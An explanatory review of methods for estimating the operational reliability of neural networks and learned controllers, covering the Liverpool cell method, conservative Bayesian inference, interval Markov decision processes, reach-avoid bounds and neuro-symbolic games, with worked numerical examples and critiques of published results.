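Huang moved in this direction for a practical reason. In his November 2021 slides, *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning*, he argued that nobody can eliminate adversarial examples from deep learning, so researchers should aim for an acceptable level of safety and consider how people use the models.

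### Dividing the input space into cells

The Liverpool method cuts the input space into small cells. For each cell, it estimates the probability that the next input falls there and the failure rate inside it, then adds up the products:

pmi = Op₁ · λ₁ + Op₂ · λ₂ + … + Opₘ · λₘ.

An imaginary classifier's inputs fall into three cells, with probabilities in use of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. Its pmi is 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.0227, and almost 90% of that comes from the rarest cell.

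Both factors are estimates, so the method also tracks their variances. If the errors are independent, each cell adds

λ² · Var(Op) + Op² · Var(λ) + Var(Op) · Var(λ)

to the variance of pmi. Suppose the third cell's probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 and its failure rate one of 0.03, while the other cells' errors are negligible. The standard deviation of pmi is then about 0.005. Treating pmi as normally distributed gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0227 + 1.96 × 0.005, or about 0.033.

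The cells have to be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same true class, because nobody can label every input. Earlier research found that images of different classes in real datasets are at least a distance 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use. Zhao and colleagues estimate r from the closest pair of differently labelled points in their data and make the cells slightly smaller. This estimate tends to be too large, because new data might include a closer pair but can't remove the existing one. They recommend updating the estimate as labelled data come in, and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

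Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, with two classes of points in a unit square. They estimated r as 0.004013, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimated the profile by kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve on each data point and adds the curves. They then multiplied the density at each cell's centre by the cell's area to get the cell's probability. The curves had a bandwidth of 0.2, the width of fifty cells, so the estimated profile cannot show much fine detail.

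To find the failure rate in a cell, they run the network on random points there and compare its answers with the cell's true class. If the cell contains labelled data, the labels give the true class. If it contains data from two classes, they set the failure rate to 1 as a precaution. If it contains no data, they treat the network's most frequent answer in the cell as the true class. This last rule is a serious weakness because, when the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, they take the wrong class as true and record a failure rate of zero.

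| Dataset | Test error | Failure rate averaged over cells | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, pmi is higher than the plain average because the busiest part of the square lies near the class boundary, where most errors occur. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gap between pmi and test error to the robustness of these networks. But they also assume that their data represent the profile. If the test points do too, the test error is an unbiased estimate of pmi and should not be nearly four times as high as pmi in one case and almost ten times in another. A likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which leaves out the errors that a test set reveals. The gap is smallest for the dense dataset, which fits this explanation.

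The published upper bounds don't cover the gap either. For the Siemens example, the paper lists a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% bound of 0.004899. That bound is the mean plus 1.96 times 0.000004. The formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.0088, still less than half the test error. Either the paper lists standard deviations under the wrong heading or the bounds are too low.

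### Images and the latent space

An image has too many pixels for anyone to check every cell of the input space, the same obstacle that limited branch and bound for Gaussian processes. Kernel density estimation also fails in so many dimensions because the data are too sparse. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into sixteen. They estimate the profile in this smaller latent space, on the grounds that an image's class depends on its features rather than its individual pixels. They still measure robustness on images, by decoding points from the latent space and adding random changes to the pixels.

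The first version of the method tested only the most probable latent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The estimated pmi was 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. The estimates were higher, probably because the network had to classify decoded images with uniform noise added. Unless a camera in service produces similar images, the estimates reflect the test procedure as much as the network's performance in future use.

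The journal version, by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, drops the ranking. It compresses and decodes the collected images, picks some of them at random, estimates the failure rate λ in a small neighbourhood of each, and weights the results by the estimated density w:

pmi ≈ (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

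This appears to count frequency twice. Suppose common images make up 90% of use and rare ones 10%, and both kinds take up the same volume of the latent space. If the network fails on 1% of the common images and 20% of the rare ones, pmi is 2.9%. A hundred images collected in use would include about 90 common and 10 rare ones, so their unweighted average would already give 2.9%. Weighting them by density, which is nine times as high for the common images, lowers the estimate to 1.2%. The weights would be right for cells that tile the whole space evenly, as in the Siemens example, but they are wrong for images already sampled from the profile, which is what Dong and colleagues assume their data to be. On MNIST, they found pmi far below the unweighted average and attributed this to an uneven profile, but double counting could have the same effect.

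The stated uncertainty is also incomplete. It covers only the choice of which neighbourhoods to test, because Dong and colleagues treat errors in the density and the failure rates as negligible.

### Vehicles and the safety case

Dong and colleagues, funded by the British defence laboratory Dstl, tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. The vehicle was a copy of a real model with stereo cameras and sonar. It followed a route through a virtual wave tank, recognised six kinds of object, including an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and then docked. The classifier was a version of YOLO, and the autoencoder reduced each image from 196,608 values to eight. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi.

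On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large may make the robot less reliable even though it is more robust, an effect that measuring robustness alone would not reveal.

The estimate matters to a regulator as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard study, in which engineers consider what would happen if a value passed between components were wrong, late or missing. For instance, a wrong object class could send the vehicle too close to a pipeline. A fault tree then shows how component failures combine to cause that event.

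The tree turns a target for the whole vehicle into one for the classifier. Suppose the vehicle hits a pipeline only if the classifier misreads it and a backup sonar also misses it. If the backup fails once in 100 approaches, the two failures are independent, and the owner accepts one collision in 100,000 approaches, then the classifier may misread one pipeline in 1,000. The safety case would have to show that the classifier's pmi for pipelines is below 0.001. If murky water causes both the camera and the sonar to fail, the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied, and the classifier's target has to be stricter.

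Somebody also has to decide how much risk to accept for the whole vehicle. Dong and colleagues suggest matching the performance of human divers or remote operators, but acknowledge that records of it may not exist. They develop the argument only for classification and leave out localisation, object tracking and the timing of detections.

If pmi misses its target, developers have to find and fix faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that ordinary searches waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or almost never occur. They propose looking for "operational" ones, which are relatively likely to occur in use. In the three-cell example, removing every failure from the most common cell would lower pmi by only 0.0007, while halving the failure rate in the rarest cell would lower it by 0.01. A search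 therefore needs to consider both how common an input is and how often the network fails near it. The paper presents an initial design and a research plan, so it isn't evidence that such testing improves reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another approach is to treat the whole system as a black box and count tests drawn from the operational profile. The classical calculation already used for noisy images requires 29,956 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001. This calculation leaves out what the assessor already knows, such as how carefully engineers built and checked the system.

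Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Few assessors could justify so much detail, yet the details can determine the result when failures are rare. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the claim.

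Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 0.00001, and has no other beliefs about it. The system then passes 10,000 independent tests. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.00001, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 10% just above 0.0001, where the claim is false but a long run of successes is still as likely as possible. The probability that the rate is at most 0.0001 is then

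0.9 · (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 · (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 · (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰]
≈ 0.8144 / (0.8144 + 0.0368) ≈ 0.957.

Every other prior that fits the belief gives at least 95.7%. The assessor reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests, less than a third of the number the classical calculation requires. But the assessor was 90% confident before testing, and the 10,000 tests added less than six percentage points. With weaker prior beliefs, the method needs more tests than the classical calculation.

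| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.00001 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in at most 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 8,300 |
| 50% | About 32,700 |
| 10% | About 57,100 |

The two 95% figures also mean different things. The classical figure means that a system with a failure rate above 0.0001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the failure rate is low enough, given the tests and the prior beliefs.

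*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used the classical approach and found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. With the paper's method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

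A single failed test can remove most or all of the guaranteed confidence. In the example with 10,000 tests, suppose the assessor also believes that the failure rate can't be below one in ten million. If one test fails, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95.7% to about 2.4%, because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% probability at a failure rate of one in ten million, where a failure would be extremely unlikely. Without a lower limit on the rate, the confidence falls to zero. These beliefs also can't support a claim stricter than 0.00001, however many tests the system passes.

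### From City to Liverpool

The method comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote about validating "ultrahigh dependability" in 1993, when researchers were pointing out that some safety targets are too strict to confirm with any feasible amount of testing. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Littlewood and three colleagues set out a formal basis for conservative claims about software. Early applications included nuclear protection systems, where assessors expect no failures.

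Xingyu Zhao brought this approach to the study of neural networks. He was at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh when he wrote *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) with Strigini, Kizito Salako of City and others. This paper, the first version of the self-driving car study, extended the method to tests that include some failures. By 2021 Zhao was at Liverpool, and Strigini is thanked for his comments in the paper that introduced the cell method.

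The Liverpool group's interest in failure rates in use therefore owes more to software reliability research than to PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) had already combined the two traditions. It used conservative Bayesian inference, the City method, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from data that contained no such failures. It then used the estimate in a probabilistic model of the robot, since model checking needs this probability but can't produce it by itself.

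### Changing profiles and repeated tests

Both methods assume the future will resemble the period when the data were collected. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can build a profile from past products, simulations and expert judgement, and that this requires no labelling. They also suggest updating the profile during operation and watching for sudden changes. Updating would help with gradual drift, but an estimate made before deployment can't account for conditions that nobody has foreseen.

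Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs after a change of city or software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, and its makers want to make the same claim about another city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the version that the claim is about, which is demanding when developers keep retraining the network.

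Independence is also doubtful, because successive camera frames look much alike. If the 10,000 tests in the earlier example were really 100 different scenes, each repeated 100 times with the same result, the guaranteed confidence would be 90.1% instead of 95.7%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the conservative method to tests that may depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad report, in the review of related work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), that even small departures from independence can have a large effect.

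The cell method also assumes that its estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify and say they adopted it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. The probabilities of all the cells come from one density estimate, so an error in that estimate affects many of them together.

### Labels and failure records

Both methods need someone to decide whether each answer was right. Dong and colleagues admit that their rule for empty cells is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions, which would have to be found first. They also doubt that any equally rigorous method for neural networks makes weaker assumptions, but even if they're right, the estimates could still be inaccurate.

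When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the recorded outcome may not show whether the braking prevented a crash or wasn't needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but their calculations don't include the uncertainty in labelling interventions as necessary or unnecessary.

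They show instead that missing detail can make a cautious method too optimistic. A monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. Suppose it passes enough tests to give 95% confidence and then fails once. If the assessor records only that it failed, a finite number of further successes restores the 95%. If the assessor also records the type of failure, but has a lower limit only for the total failure rate, no number of successes is enough. A sceptic can then argue that a good monitor would almost never fail in that particular way, so the failure is overwhelming evidence of a bad one. Leaving out the type of failure hides this argument and makes the result more favourable. If the assessor can justify a separate lower limit for each type of failure, a finite number of successes is enough again.

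### Where the prior comes from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the 90% in the self-driving example on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, together with simulation and verification of the car's simpler safety components. An emergency stop that contains no neural network, for example, is easier to verify than the rest of the car. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews with experts, which let others inspect the judgement but can't establish a single correct value. When several values are defensible, they advise checking whether the conclusion changes from one to another.

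Zhao, Huang and colleagues present the cell method as another source of prior knowledge for road testing. This would link the two methods, but it is risky while the cell method's estimates can fall well below the test error. The conservative method would not protect against a wrong belief stated by the assessor, because it only guards against unjustified detail in the prior.

In the 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad also stress that the conservative choice of prior depends on the claim, because the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. They show that an apparently neutral prior can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Claiming a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure requires 4,602 successful tests under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. The conservative method, using only three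 broad ranges taken from that prior, requires 46,861. The additional detail in the uniform prior accounts for the difference of more than 40,000 tests.

### Language models and uncertain profiles

For a chatbot, the profile includes what people ask, in which language and with what background documents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents HIP-LLM, which represents uncertain probabilities as ranges instead of single values. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that, in the HIP-LLM evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks the first kind nine times in ten would get correct answers about 87% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%. The profiles in that evaluation were illustrations,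 not measurements of what people ask. Real usage records have gaps because some tasks are rare, privacy rules limit what companies can keep, and users give feedback selectively.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to systems of several language models working together. It estimates each model's failure probability for each type of task, combines these according to how the models are connected, and averages over a range of possible profiles. It derives this range from the usage log using the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged tasks are of one type, that type's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where the assessor chooses s to set the prior's weight.

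Suppose a system fails on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 5 of the 20 tasks in its log were hard. With s = 2, the share of hard tasks lies between 23% and 32%, and the overall failure rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. A log of 2,000 tasks with the same proportions narrows the range for the failure rate to between 5.7% and 5.8%. The range accounts for uncertainty from a short log, but not for later changes in what users ask for.

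## Neural networks inside probabilistic models

A failure rate per input treats each input as a separate test, but a robot's decisions affect what it senses next. A small steering error changes the robot's position and therefore its next camera image, and the errors can build up until the robot recovers or crashes. PRISM was built to analyse such sequences, but it needs a finite set of states, and a network's inputs vary continuously. Researchers connected with both groups have addressed this in several ways.

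### Controllers with faulty hardware

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) calculated how likely a controller trained this way is to fail when its hardware is unreliable. Their method, MOSAIC, requires exact equations for the physical system and a known probability for each fault. In the experiments, the hardware mistakenly repeated an action with probability 0.2.

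For a single starting position, the calculation is simple. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps lead to at most 2⁷ = 128 end positions, and a small Markov chain gives the failure probability. But a pendulum can start from infinitely many positions. MOSAIC therefore works with boxes, each covering a range of angles and speeds:

1. Split each box into parts where the network always chooses the same action. To do this, MOSAIC adds a final layer whose output is negative exactly where the network chooses a given action, then bounds that output. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, it halves the box and tries again.
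2. For each part and each possible fault, compute a new box that contains every position the pendulum could reach next.
3. Repeat with the new boxes until the time limit, leaving out any box that touches the failure region.
4. Use PRISM to compute the highest probability of failure.

The result is a Markov decision process. The controller always follows its network, so the choices in this process represent only uncertainty about where in the box the pendulum is. The worst choices therefore give an upper bound on the failure probability for every position in the starting box. If the bound is too high, MOSAIC splits the starting box and repeats the calculation.

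Bacci and Parker tested controllers with three layers of 64 neurons. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, the model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 refinements, which revealed more safe starting positions. The run took about 50 minutes. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables, the model had up to 75,000 states and the run took about 30 minutes.

These guarantees cover only seven time steps, whereas training runs lasted up to 1,000. MOSAIC also computes no lower bounds, so a high figure may result from either a dangerous controller or boxes that are too coarse. Bacci and Parker propose addressing both limits in future work.

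### A three-state example with interval probabilities

MOSAIC's controllers always choose the same action in the same position. Other policies choose at random, with probabilities that vary by position, so the probability of an outcome can differ within a box. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Bacci and Parker solved this in 2022 with interval Markov decision processes, which give each transition a range of probabilities.

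Suppose a balancing robot can be steady, tilted or fallen, and bounds on its network give these ranges for each step:

| From | To steady | To tilted | To fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.85–0.95 | 0.05–0.15 | 0 |
| Tilted | 0.60–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.05–0.15 |

To find the worst case, give the most dangerous next state as much probability as the ranges allow, then the second most dangerous. From "tilted", the robot falls with probability 0.15. It must return to "steady" with probability at least 0.60, so it stays tilted with probability 0.25. Let s(k) and t(k) be the highest probabilities of falling within k steps from "steady" and "tilted". Then s(0) = t(0) = 0, and

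s(k+1) = 0.85 · s(k) + 0.15 · t(k),
t(k+1) = 0.60 · s(k) + 0.25 · t(k) + 0.15.

For the lowest probabilities, the same method favours the safest next state.

| Steps | Fall from steady | Fall from tilted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05–0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0025–0.0225 | 0.0575–0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.0053–0.0473 | 0.0606–0.2104 |

The probability that a steady robot falls within three steps is therefore between about 0.5% and 4.7%. This proves that the robot meets a 5% limit, but does not settle whether it meets a 1% limit. Splitting the boxes would narrow the ranges. The upper figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst point of each box at every step, and a real robot may be unable to pass through all those points in one run.

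### Risk levels from trial runs

The Liverpool group built a Markov chain from observed behaviour rather than the network's weights. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, studied a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that uses a laser scanner to drive around obstacles. The chain has five states. Four are ranges of distance to the nearest obstacle, one for more than 3 metres and three for shorter distances, and the fifth is a crash.

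Dong and colleagues recorded about 300 missions for each analysis and counted the moves between states. For example, if the robot was in one state 400 times and moved closer to an obstacle 60 of those times, they would estimate the probability of that move as 60/400 = 0.15. They then used PRISM to compute several properties of the chain. "Safety" is the probability of finishing without a crash. "Robustness" is the share of missions that finish safely among those that reach the riskiest distance.

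As sensor noise increased, safety and robustness fell, but "resilience" rose. Resilience is higher when the robot spends less time close to obstacles, and it is defined only for successful missions. Dong and colleagues suggest that the riskiest routes ended in crashes and so dropped out of the calculation. Training stabilised resilience but did not improve it, because the reward did not include resilience.

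PRISM's calculations are only as accurate as the estimated chain. Dong and colleagues did not compute confidence intervals, though they checked that the results changed little beyond 300 missions. But 300 missions are too few to measure rare crashes. If none of them ends in a crash, we can conclude only that the crash rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

The chain also leaves out the robot's direction. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. The model ends each mission with a fixed probability per step, so if missions last 100 steps on average, about 10% of them end within the first ten steps, which may be too soon for the real robot to reach its goal.

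Counting crashes directly would avoid both assumptions. The chain is more useful when engineers want to combine trial runs with other evidence, such as a hazard analysis. Dong and colleagues recommend this and cite Zhao's earlier model checking of robots, which drew on the reliability research at City.

### Reaching a goal with learned dynamics

MOSAIC needs equations for the physical system, but engineers may not have them. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) learned the system's behaviour from data instead. Their Bayesian neural network predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action. The reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe region first. In PRISM's notation, this would be P=? [¬hazard U≤N goal].

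The calculation runs backwards from the deadline. Let V(k, x) be the probability of success from state x at time k. At time N, it is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times, it is 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and in all other states the average of V(k+1, x′) over the predicted next states x′.

This average has no formula for a Bayesian neural network, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound for each. They pick a target value v, then use the weight boxes from the group's 2020 method. A box passes if every network in it takes every point of the cell to places where the next step's lower bound is at least v. The cell's own bound is

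v · ηⁿ · (total posterior probability of the boxes that pass).

The factor ηⁿ allows for random noise. In each of the n state variables, the noise stays within an assumed range with probability η.

Suppose a robot must go from cell A through cell B to the goal, and the noise factor is 0.96. If boxes with 95% of the posterior take all of B to the goal, the bound for B is 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912. If boxes with 90% take all of A to B, the bound for A is 0.912 × 0.96 × 0.90 ≈ 0.788. The true probability may be higher, because networks in the remaining 10% might also take the robot to the goal.

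To design a controller, the method tries 100 possible actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest bound. It works backwards in time, so it has already computed the best later actions. Wicker and colleagues tested this on a simulated object that moves around obstacles in a plane and is described by two position variables and two velocity variables. The time limit was 50 steps, and the Bayesian neural network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

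| Obstacles | Controller | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One | Synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three | Learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three | Synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag of five | Learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag of five | Synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

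The synthesised controllers raised the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. These figures do not support the factor of eight to nine claimed for one task in the paper's introduction. Certification took six hours on 90 processor cores, and synthesis took eight hours. Halving the width of the cells in all four dimensions would produce 16 times as many cells.

Some of the bounds also look higher than the formula allows. Wicker and colleagues set η to 0.99, so with four variables the noise factor is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961. This is the highest bound a state outside the goal can have, and a state ten steps away can have at most 0.67. But for the synthesised controller with one obstacle, dividing the average bound by the share of certified states gives about 0.98. To reach that average, about 40% of those states would have to be in the goal, with all the others one step away. The experiments may have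 handled noise differently from the formula.

A higher certificate can also come from an overconfident model. With one obstacle, the learned controller's average bound was 0.399 when Wicker and colleagues trained the Bayesian network by variational inference (VI) and 0.212 when they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The VI model's uncertainty was five to ten times smaller, and they note that VI tends to underestimate uncertainty. After synthesis, the bounds were much closer, at 0.762 and 0.789.

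Network depth also affects the bounds. In a separate test with 12 neurons per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one layer to 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer figure to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long, so at least part of the fall came from the method rather than the system.

The strongest assumption is that the model draws new weights at every step. A real robot's unknown properties, such as its weight or the friction of its wheels, usually stay the same throughout a run. Suppose half the posterior describes a motor that can climb a ramp to the goal, half describes one that can't, and failed attempts do no harm. Over five attempts, the probability of success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, if the weights are redrawn each time, but only 50% if they are fixed. A valid lower bound for the model can therefore be too high for a robot whose properties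 are fixed but unknown. Wicker and colleagues state the assumption and describe it as common in the literature.

### Games with neural perception

In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) used neural networks to model how players in a game perceive their surroundings. Each player has a finite number of internal states and actions. A network turns the exact state of the surroundings into one of a finite number of percepts, such as the grid square that contains another car. The players act at the same time, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

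PRISM-games solves games with finitely many states, but here the cars' positions are continuous. Yan and colleagues divide the continuous space using the preimage of each percept. For a ReLU network, each preimage consists of finitely many polytopes.

For example, suppose a car drives towards a barrier along a road from position 4 to position 0, moving 0.5 at each step. When its position is below 1.3, its network outputs "near", and the car earns a reward of 1 and stops. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor of 0.6. The value is therefore 1 at every position below 1.3, 0.6 from 1.3 to 1.8, and 0.36 from 1.8 to 2.3, and continuing this way covers the whole road with only seven regions.

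If the network also wrongly outputs "near" between 3.0 and 3.1, that stretch needs its own region. So does the stretch from 3.5 to 3.6, because a car there reaches the misclassified stretch in one step. The road then has eleven regions. A small mistake by the network changes the value of positions where its output is correct.

The full method is a form of value iteration. In each round, it splits the regions until all the points in a region lead to the same next regions. It then takes one point from each region, lists the payoffs for every pair of actions, and finds the best random strategies by linear programming. The resulting value applies to the whole region. Yan and colleagues prove that, after every round, the values are constant within each of finitely many regions, and that they converge to the value of the game. The proof assumes that rewards are constant within regions and that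 movements preserve this finite structure.

As usual for value iteration, the algorithm stops when the values change by less than a chosen ε. With a discount factor of 0.6, the remaining error is at most 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 times ε, if the algorithm measures the change in every region. Yan and colleagues suggest comparing the values at a finite set of points, which would give this guarantee only if the points cover all the regions.

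Their case study has two cars in a square car park, four units wide, with two parking spaces. The red car tries to park and the blue car tries to crash into it. If red sees that both cars are heading for the same space and blue is closer, it switches to the other space with probability 0.5. The algorithm took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, just over an hour. It ended with 8,192 regions, from an 8 by 8 grid for each car and two possible target spaces.

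However, the timed run used a linear regression model, whose percepts are plain squares, rather than a neural network. Yan and colleagues also describe a network with ten hidden neurons, but use it only to show what the perception regions would look like. The slanted boundaries of those regions could produce many more pieces as the cars move, so the run time is weak evidence of how much computation neural perception would need.

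The result is also hard to interpret as a safety guarantee. The model counts a crash when the network assigns both cars to the same grid square, regardless of where they actually are. Discounting also reduces the penalty for later crashes, from 1,000 to 360 after two steps, so in one part of the car park the red car takes a detour that only postpones an unavoidable crash.

### Acting on percepts alone

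Yan and colleagues also assume that the players know the exact state when they choose their actions. The percepts affect the rewards and the available moves, but a player can base its strategy on information that its network does not provide, whereas a real car can act only on its sensor data.

In a partially observable model, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in, called a belief, and updates it after each percept. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes partially observable extensions for a single agent and for two players, only one of whom has limited information.

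One example is a vehicle approaching a pedestrian who may step into the road. The vehicle's network, trained on video data, predicts the pedestrian's intention. The vehicle then speeds up or slows down to make a crash as unlikely as possible. The worst-case assumption is that the pedestrian knows everything and tries to cause a crash. This also simplifies the calculation, because the pedestrian can work out what the vehicle believes.

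The algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on the value and can stop at any time. A later version computes the lower bound in advance and solves one linear programme at each step while the vehicle is moving. The theory assumes that the game has a single value, which is not guaranteed in this setting.

The networks in these examples receive coordinates rather than images. The parking network maps a position to a grid square, and the surroundings in the pedestrian example are two successive positions, or four numbers. To analyse a camera-based system in the same way, engineers would need a model of how each scene produces an image, including the effects of lighting and weather. Images also have thousands of dimensions, so the computation would face the same problem that limited the group's other methods.

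Kwiatkowska's slides also describe a more scalable approach for a robot moving through a crowd. A learned model predicts where people will walk, and conformal prediction puts a statistical margin around each prediction. A "shield" then blocks actions that would make the risk too high. Unlike the game-based approach, this method does not analyse the predictor's internal structure, so it does not produce the exact regions but can use real pedestrian data.

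### Evidence of PRISM's influence

Bacci and Parker used PRISM to solve their models of learned controllers, as did Dong and colleagues. Bacci and Parker also name a 2010 method for simplifying Markov decision processes, by Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Mark Kattenbelt, as perhaps the closest to their own in spirit. Norman and Parker co-authored the work on games, but its program was a Python prototype separate from PRISM, and its theory came from earlier mathematical work on stochastic games.

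Wicker and colleagues drew on more varied sources. They cite Kwiatkowska's work for the link between reach-avoid properties and temporal logic. Their backward calculation comes from control theory, including a 2008 paper by co-author Alessandro Abate, and their weight boxes come from research on adversarial examples.

FUN2MODEL's full title is "From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning". Its report to CORDIS for the period to March 2024 contrasts neural networks, which learn associations as functions, with models of agents that have beliefs and goals and interact with one another. The project had four objectives: to develop probabilistic verification for decisions based on machine learning, to develop a framework for games between agents, to find a way to build large probabilistic models from parts, and to carry out case studies. It planned to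 extend PRISM "where practically feasible".

This shows that the group intended to bring the two subjects together, but not that PRISM led to the first probabilistic guarantees. The group had published its Gaussian process certificates a year before the project began, and grant applicants have good reason to stress continuity with their best-known work. The results also only partly followed the plan. By 2024, the project had extended PRISM-games and added neural perception to its game models, but its guarantees for ordinary networks relied on convex relaxation. The CORDIS software list includes PREMAP and Wicker's program, DeepBayes, separately from the PRISM releases.

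Kwiatkowska's lectures suggest that the two subjects developed side by side. The list on her University of Oxford page begins in 2002, and many of its early titles concern quantitative or probabilistic verification. Neural networks first appear in a title in 2017, without mention of probability. In September 2020, she gave a keynote on deep learning "with Provable Guarantees" and an invited talk on probabilistic model checking for strategic decisions. Titles are weak evidence, since a lecture can cover both subjects even if its title names only one. In 2022, she did present the work on Bayesian networks at QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems.

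By May 2025, her slides made the connection explicit. In them, she describes probabilistic verification tools such as PRISM as "limited to state-based models" and asks whether researchers can extend the approach to neural networks. She also gives reasons for the change that are unrelated to PRISM: requiring that no adversarial examples exist is too strict, and ordinary networks can be overconfident, whereas a Bayesian network can represent uncertainty.

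Another explanation, which Huang gives for the change at Liverpool, is the amount of computation that exact search requires. This fits his group's sampling methods well, but it does not explain Oxford's Bayesian certificates, which are harder to compute than certificates for a single network of the same size. The Bayesian certificates address uncertainty in the model rather than reducing the computation needed for the original problem.

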